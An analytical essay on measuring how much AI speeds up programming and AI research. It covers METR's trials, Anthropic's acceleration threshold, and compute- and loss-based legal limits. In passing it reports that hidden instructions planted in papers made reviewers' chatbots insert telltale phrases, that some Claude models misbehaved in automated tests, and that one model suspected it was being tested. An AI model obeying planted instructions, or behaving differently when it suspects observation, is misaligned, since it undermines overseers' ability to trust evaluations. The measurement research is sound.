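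The researchers tracked this, so readers can roughly correct for it. Among participants with less education, 81% of those offered the assistant used it and about 11% of the comparison group used AI covertly, a difference of 70 percentage points. Access to the assistant raised their scores by 1.24 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Dividing by 0.70 gives an effect of about 1.8 standard deviations for people whose AI use depended on their group, assuming access affected scores only through use. METR could not make a similar correction because it had no times for tasks that developers never submitted.

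The correction is much less certain when nobody knows how many people broke the rules. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, randomised some of its 2026 reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a rule that allowed limited use, such as polishing text. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report three very different signs of how well the ban worked:

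- Hidden instructions in the papers, which made a chatbot insert telltale phrases, caught about 1.5% of reviews under the ban.
- In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The survey left out people whom the conference had already caught.
- A program that detects AI-written text classed only 48% of reviews from people randomised to the ban as human-written, against 35% from those randomised to the looser rule.

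The two randomised groups gave papers almost identical scores. Kim and colleagues argue that noncompliance alone cannot explain this, because the ban did change how much people used AI. The change may have been small, though. If the detector is right, AI use differed between the groups by only 13 percentage points, and the trial could have missed an effect of half a point on the six-point scale. The survey suggests a difference nearer 69 percentage points, in which case the trial would probably have detected an effect much larger than a tenth of a point. Neither measure is ideal, since a reviewer may use a chatbot to understand a paper and then write the review unaided, and detectors can mistake polished human writing for AI text.

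The ICML trial had a selection problem like METR's. It randomised only reviewers who would accept either rule, which excluded the 16% who preferred the ban and the roughly one third who had asked for the looser rule, the people keenest to use AI.

People in a comparison group can use AI unintentionally through search engines. METR's first trial allowed search engines in the condition without AI, although some of them used AI internally. *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ten programmers working on unfamiliar code, had to forbid its comparison group from using the AI summaries in web search results. Researchers who compare a chatbot with ordinary internet access, as in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), now have to decide what ordinary access includes.

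### What METR measured next

METR listed six other ways to study AI's effect on programmers that it planned to explore. Its own publications describe most of their weaknesses.

| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may agree to work without AI | Trials become more expensive as giving up AI costs participants more time |
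| Statistics and transcripts from ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | People mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and easy to run with many people | People may misjudge how much AI helps |
| One fixed task for everyone, with or without AI | Developers can't withhold tasks | A set task is less like real work |
| Tests of agents working alone | No human comparison group | Scores are hard to translate into productivity, and the tests saturate |
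| Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none | Developers have less reason to pick and choose tasks | More developers may refuse, and the results are less precise |

METR (2026) first tried analyzing 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its staff did with Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The staff appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI, depending on the person. The person with the highest figure typically ran more than two agents at once.

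METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. The model's estimates were usually longer than people's, and several staff members gave lower estimates of their own savings. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, about 47% of the estimated time was for tasks that person would not have done without AI. Staff also spent part of the day on other things. If AI makes four hours of coding four times as productive and leaves four hours of meetings unchanged, the eight-hour day would have taken 20 hours without AI, an overall speed-up of 2.5 times.

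Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. It asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for less important tasks.

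The answers may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had judged their speed in the first trial. The median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found a slowdown, though it studied different people and measured time rather than value.

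MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%. But developers who used AI produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than those who did not. The researchers attribute the smaller gains in output to stages of the work that still depend on people. Release counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but the comparison still requires developers who don't use AI.

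In November METR ran a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which all participants used AI on the same assigned task. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and eight hours of working time to make a program for training a language model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared only the two models, it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI would have been.

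## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

Nobody had promised to act on the results of METR's trials, which were research projects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a similar measurement problem but has promised to act on the results. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a capability threshold for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. On 10 November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

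### What counts as a doubling

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could do the jobs of the company's whole research and engineering staff for a competitive price. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to that. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, which has several conditions:

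- Anthropic observes, or expects, as much progress in a year as two years would bring at the baseline pace.
- The doubling holds against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
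- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic reached this wording in stages. In February, it argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document accompanying the model), it compared its progress with a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the overall pace. In May, METR reviewed the February argument and objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it automated everything. The current policy took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes.

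The April wording suggests that AI alone must double the pace. Under the July wording, the threshold would still be met if AI supplied 70% of the extra speed and more computing power supplied the rest.

Meeting it commits Anthropic to several plans. The company intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models are pursuing the goals it intended. Anthropic separates these plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

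### The missing baseline

To know whether AI has doubled its pace of progress, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Its staff use Claude throughout their research, so the company has no group working without it for comparison. Other inputs are also growing, so AI may not account for all of any speedup.

Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some scale before AI helped much, and now gain 20. Over the same period, the company has hired more researchers and bought more computing power. If those additions alone would have raised the pace to 12 points, AI accounts for 8 of the 10 extra points. If they would have raised it to 17, AI accounts for 3. The models gain 20 points a year in both cases, so AI's share of the increase depends on an estimate of how fast they would have improved without its help.

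### Research tests and staff surveys

Researchers can avoid the baseline problem by giving a model research tasks and scoring the results. But *wunan's shortform*, an internet forum post, cites an Anthropic system card that described all the company's AI research tests as close to saturation. Harder tests could replace them, but it would still be difficult to infer a company's pace of research from the scores.

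Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI increases their output. In the same system card, the median answer among heavy users was two times, and the mean was more than three times. By March 2026, the median in a company survey had reached four times. wunan doubts such figures because the programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR raised a similar objection in May. It thought the staff survey in the February risk report provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. Much of the rest of the company's case relied on non-public material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

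METR nevertheless agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by the time of the review it had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The absence of such reports is some evidence here because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, so many outsiders had a chance to notice. It would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

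### Eight times as much code

Code output is easier to measure than research progress. In its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that staff considered Claude's code somewhat worse than human code in late 2025, about equal by the time of the essay, and likely to be better within a year.

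Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July what eight times the code would mean for research. He used a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, for output that depends on two kinds of work:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable, and assumed that AI didn't help with the other half. Researcher output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

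That is the gain per researcher, but progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa took a second formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, multiplying labour by 2.83 multiplies overall research speed by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double research speed, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

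These results depend heavily on how much time researchers used to spend coding, as the same formulas show for other values.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher output | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 times | 1.41 times |
| 50% | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| 70% | 4.29 times | 2.23 times |

The overall speed doubles when the share is about 61%. Whether eight times the code means a doubling in speed therefore depends on how a typical researcher spent the week several years ago, and Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about that.

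He is more confident about another assumption, which is how far Cobb-Douglas lets extra code make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and running experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for code output to have risen eightfold. Researcher output would still rise 2.75 times because faster coding would free so much time. If code is a very good substitute, researchers will now spend 95% of their time on it, so AI must have made coding only 4.2 times faster, and researcher output would rise 3.07 times. Both results are close to 2.83 because a given amount of extra code can come from faster coding or from more time spent coding, and the two roughly offset each other.

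Kwa's main caveats concern the code itself:

- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4.
- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this alone brings researcher output down to between 2.33 and 2.66 times. Allowing for longer code as well brings it to between 1.84 and 2.08.
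- People may write code that they would never have written by hand and that adds little to research, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another.
- They may spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

With the lower range of 1.84 to 2.08, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of only 1.4 to 1.5 times. But the calculation also leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, researcher output would rise to 3.22 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times. He presents his assumptions and conclusion as personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

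Kwa tried to explain why Anthropic said in April that it was "well short" of the threshold even though its code output was rising sharply. The company had said the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. He thinks the most likely explanation is that he and the company were estimating different things. This doesn't reassure him, because computing power is tripling every year and the threshold doesn't count progress that comes from it. In one of his examples, compute grows eightfold in two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Research would then be about five times as fast by the time Anthropic reached a doubling attributable to AI.

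In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in the opposite direction, starting with a doubling in the pace of AI progress and working out how much more research labour it would require. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute, so if algorithms supply all of the acceleration, they must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both research labour and compute for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that sustaining a doubling for several months would take about ten times as much labour.

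This is far above Kwa's 3.5. In Cotra's model, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast, so Anthropic's staff would need to have become dramatically faster for the company to be near its threshold. She notes that staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from using internal models. But self-reports have a poor record, and a rough match with a very uncertain calculation makes these only slightly more credible.

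### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Measuring the pace directly avoids these chains of assumptions, though explaining what caused it does not. On 5 November METR published two documents based on unusually deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

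The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Including harder benchmarks helps the index keep measuring progress after strong models reach the top of the easier ones. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
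|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where a computer or an expert can say whether an answer is right. Progress may be slower on much of the work of running a company, which is less well specified.

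METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably influenced the early acceleration in late 2025. If 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.72. That would fall short of the doubling attributable to AI that Anthropic described in April. Under the July wording, 80% is clearly a substantial part, but it is uncertain whether the total has reached 2.

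In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the share is less than half. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is writing about compute for experiments.

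Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI quadruples research labour and compute stays the same, research becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the company responds by also quadrupling its compute for experiments, research becomes four times as fast. The company would not have bought all that compute without AI, yet an analyst who follows the policy would attribute the compute's contribution to a factor other than AI. The acceleration is still visible, but the response makes its cause harder to establish. Spending records could help separate planned growth from growth that AI prompted, but someone would still have to judge what Anthropic would have bought without AI.

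### Released models and internal ones

Outsiders can plot the scores of Anthropic's released models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who did so could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

A one-time jump in scores is easy to confuse with a lasting acceleration when few models have come out since. Suppose a company's best score rises by 5 points every six months, from 100 to 105 to 110, and the next model scores 120. If the following models score 125 and 130, the company made one large advance and then returned to its old pace. If they score 130 and 140, the pace has doubled.

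SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to METR's 1.9, and Mowshowitz argues that a single jump no longer explains the results. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's margin of error. The internal models' scores matter more than that increase because they extend the trend line past the jump.

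A developer may hold a model back because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run, or because testing takes time. Public data on model capabilities then lags the developer's own by some months. If the delay between training and release stays constant, outsiders see the right trend late. If the delay grows as models become more capable, released models understate the pace of progress for as long as the delay is growing, and an acceleration can look like steady progress.

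### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its competitors develop AI faster.

Anthropic did not redact the capability index scores, so readers can check the pace of progress, but they can check much less about the threshold's other conditions. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the full report, notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. It also redacted its analysis of what might slow progress, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue, and its forecasts for future models.

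Anthropic has a serious reason for not publishing the material. If it showed which uses of AI speed up research most, publishing it could help competitors do the same, and the policy treats such acceleration as a danger. But this reason gets stronger as AI gets better at research, so the evidence is likely to become scarcer as it becomes more important. It is hard to say how much of this secrecy is a response to AI's abilities, since technology companies kept their research methods secret long before AI could help with them.

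METR limited the loss by keeping the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the withheld evidence exists and roughly what it concerns. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very unsure how to put it together.

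### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in July

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning.

Anthropic had published a more reassuring account in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said AI was making research at the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible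 that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. The measurement was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers of the public version would have learned that Anthropic thought it was probably below the threshold, but not how close it was.

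Anthropic has also defended its view of what caused the 2025 speed-up. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced it, though it believed that its models had been key to sustaining the faster pace. METR's view is similar, and the two differed mainly over how plainly to report the uncertainty.

The company's published position moved quickly over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
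|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | Well short of a doubling |
| August | Risk report | Significantly faster, but not by a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | It had failed to identify one in time before, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
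| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | It has met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress |

Zinner points out that the last two entries are compatible, because the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. Cotra had gone further on 6 November, writing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, on her reading of METR's report and the policy. She based this judgement on progress up to October, so it does not conflict with the doubts about July.

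It makes practical sense for Anthropic to count expectations, because a company can benchmark a model only after it has finished the research behind the model and trained it. A steeper trend in scores therefore reflects work done months earlier. Anthropic describes much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". If it waited for scores to clearly show a doubling, the safeguards would start after the acceleration they are meant to govern.

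The company can also form an expectation however its staff work, even if no comparison group remains. But outsiders have to take that expectation largely on trust. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. The company says it is still assessing the data and considering what meeting the threshold implies, and that it will publish more.

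## Training compute as a legal trigger

Laws in Europe and California impose extra duties when a model's training compute exceeds a fixed figure. A developer can count training compute, whereas Anthropic's threshold depends on a pace of progress that its staff can only estimate.

Laws with compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for danger because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and there is no agreed measure of danger to write into a statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, that a developer can estimate the figure before building the model, and that the companies that run the data centres may be able to verify it. A capability test can't start until there is a model to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that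 only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rules burden few firms.

### What the laws attach to the number

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The developer must also notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able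 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model above the threshold is a "frontier model", and a company that trains one is a "frontier developer". *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework, reporting critical incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish the framework, but every frontier developer has to publish a shorter report when it releases a new frontier model.

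### The same capability from less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It drops below the European threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. A company could then build a model as capable as the one that first worried legislators without reaching either threshold.

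Growth in spending has the opposite effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for leading models doubles about every six months, or grows fourfold a year. If that continues, more and more models will exceed a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. A legislator who wants to cover a fixed level of capability would have to divide the threshold by six every year, while one who wants to cover only the few largest runs would have to multiply it by four, so no single threshold can do both for long.

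This failure is mostly ordinary technical drift. Developers would look for ways to train with less compute whether or not AI had become dangerous, and legislators can correct for it by lowering the threshold, much as researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one. The failure could become more closely tied to capability if AI systems take over the search for these methods. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

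### Figures that outsiders have to guess

A threshold is useful to outsiders only if they know which models have crossed it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI left the figure out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which academic researchers score developers on what they disclose, lists training compute among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed the criteria and added companies.

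Outsiders estimate training compute when it is undisclosed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that these estimates had typically been too high for Anthropic. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

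Vladimir Nesov's reply to that post shows how far off an estimate can be. Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered his guesses after the disclosure. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it is trained on). For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count.

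| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, by the rule of thumb | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Both changes are plausible, and together they cut the estimate by a factor of four, moving the models from above California's threshold to below it. The earlier figure could easily have led to the wrong answer on a forecasting question about when a company would first pass 10^26.

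Nesov points out that Kaplan's "most" is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, having used more than 10^26. If any of them did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but it owes no frontier-model report for its smaller releases, however capable they are. Kaplan's "under 10^26" also doesn't show which models exceed the European threshold, and it relies on Anthropic's own count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on developers' figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

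Secrecy about compute is only partly a response to what AI can do. Companies have commercial reasons to hide their methods, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, but OpenAI also cited safety in 2023. More recently, concern about capability has led to more disclosure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on how well the company's models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply.

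### Limits that flatten the trend

Some proposals would ban training runs above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. The strictest would ban runs above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^22. Another would ban runs above 10^25, and the remaining two would ban them above 10^27 and require licensing or monitoring from 10^25.

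Suppose the largest training run uses 10^26 operations, and that without regulation this number would grow fourfold a year. The resulting model alarms governments, and they forbid larger runs, but efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year.

| Years after the limit | Largest run without a limit | Largest run with the limit | Compute needed to match the limited run with the original methods |
|---|---|---|---|
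| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

After two years under the limit, the best model is as capable as one trained with 36 times the compute would have been at the start, although the largest run is no bigger. A forecaster who tracks the size of the largest run might conclude that progress has stopped, when it has only slowed. Without the limit, the figure would have been 576 times. These figures assume that efficiency improves sixfold a year, but the limit could change that rate. Developers might put more effort into efficiency, or might find fewer savings without large runs to test them on.

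A legal limit on training compute would be a clear case of a response removing a warning sign, since governments would impose it because of AI's capabilities. It would also make forecasting questions about the size of future runs harder to interpret. If nobody trains a model with 10^28 operations by 2030, the reason could be that AI disappointed investors or that it frightened governments into limiting training.

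Companies have begun to make choices with similar effects. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to give staff time for security and alignment research. Anyone who plots Anthropic's largest training runs by date will see a longer gap before that model and will misread it unless they know about the delay.

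A limit on single training runs leaves out most of what a developer does with its chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data. Several proposals therefore target the research itself. Amodei has suggested that companies wait some days before using a newly trained model for capability research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that his principles for legislation also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In November, California's government published recommendations that would give the state power to cap the development and use of such self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

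Limits on research would distort another set of indicators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. It warns that these figures would probably shift if developers coordinated to slow down. Under such limits, the share of research done by AI might fall just as the models became good enough to do more of it, and a reader who didn't know about the limits could conclude that the models were weak.

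### Limits on loss instead of compute

Pachocki proposes basing the limit on *pretraining loss*, which is closer to capability than training compute is. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. A lower loss means better predictions, and *perplexity* is the same quantity on a different scale. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

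An indicator based on pretraining loss would account for efficiency gains, because a better training method lowers the loss even if compute stays the same. It can therefore reveal a change that a count of operations would miss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that measures of the finished models' capabilities did not speed up as much, and researchers don't agree on why.

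Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's scale and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The reasoning model o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

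A limit on pre-training loss would also give developers a reason to make the loss look worse. Kaplan observes that they could do so at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the last part of the training schedule, because customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a loss limit would be good but weaker than other proposals. Their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) suggests that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and would therefore predict ordinary text badly.

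Even honestly reported figures for loss per token are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to any shared limit on loss per token than it really was.

Kaplan also worries that developers would respond to a loss limit by using smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this more dangerous because reinforcement learning can amplify a flaw in one training task into bad behaviour. As preliminary evidence, he reports that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less in automated tests, although the best-behaved model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. If he is right about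 the incentives, a loss limit could leave the indicator flat while capability and risk rose.

### Questions about a fixed budget

Forecasters often try to separate better methods from bigger budgets by asking what AI will be able to do with a fixed amount of money or compute. This is difficult because everyone ends up using more than that amount. A legal limit on training compute causes a different problem, because it flattens the trend by prohibiting developers from using more.

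Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the later rate, the 2023 budget would last about four days. Suppose a forecaster had asked in 2023 whether, by the end of 2026, a company spending no more than $433 million a year on compute would build a model that could do a full day of a programmer's work. The companies with the best researchers and methods now spend far more than that, so they don't try. Smaller companies have such budgets but lack those researchers and methods, so their failure would be weak evidence that it can't be done. The question might be settled as "no", or closed without an answer, even if it could have been done.

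This is also a response, at least where the money came because customers and investors had seen what AI could do. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a ceiling on operations in a single run holds up better than a ceiling on a company's spending, since frontier models were still appearing below 10^26 operations in 2026. But the ceiling has to specify exactly which operations count, because a developer may train a small model on the output of a much larger one (distillation), and the small model's own operation count then leaves out most of the compute that made it good.

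### Staying below the line on purpose

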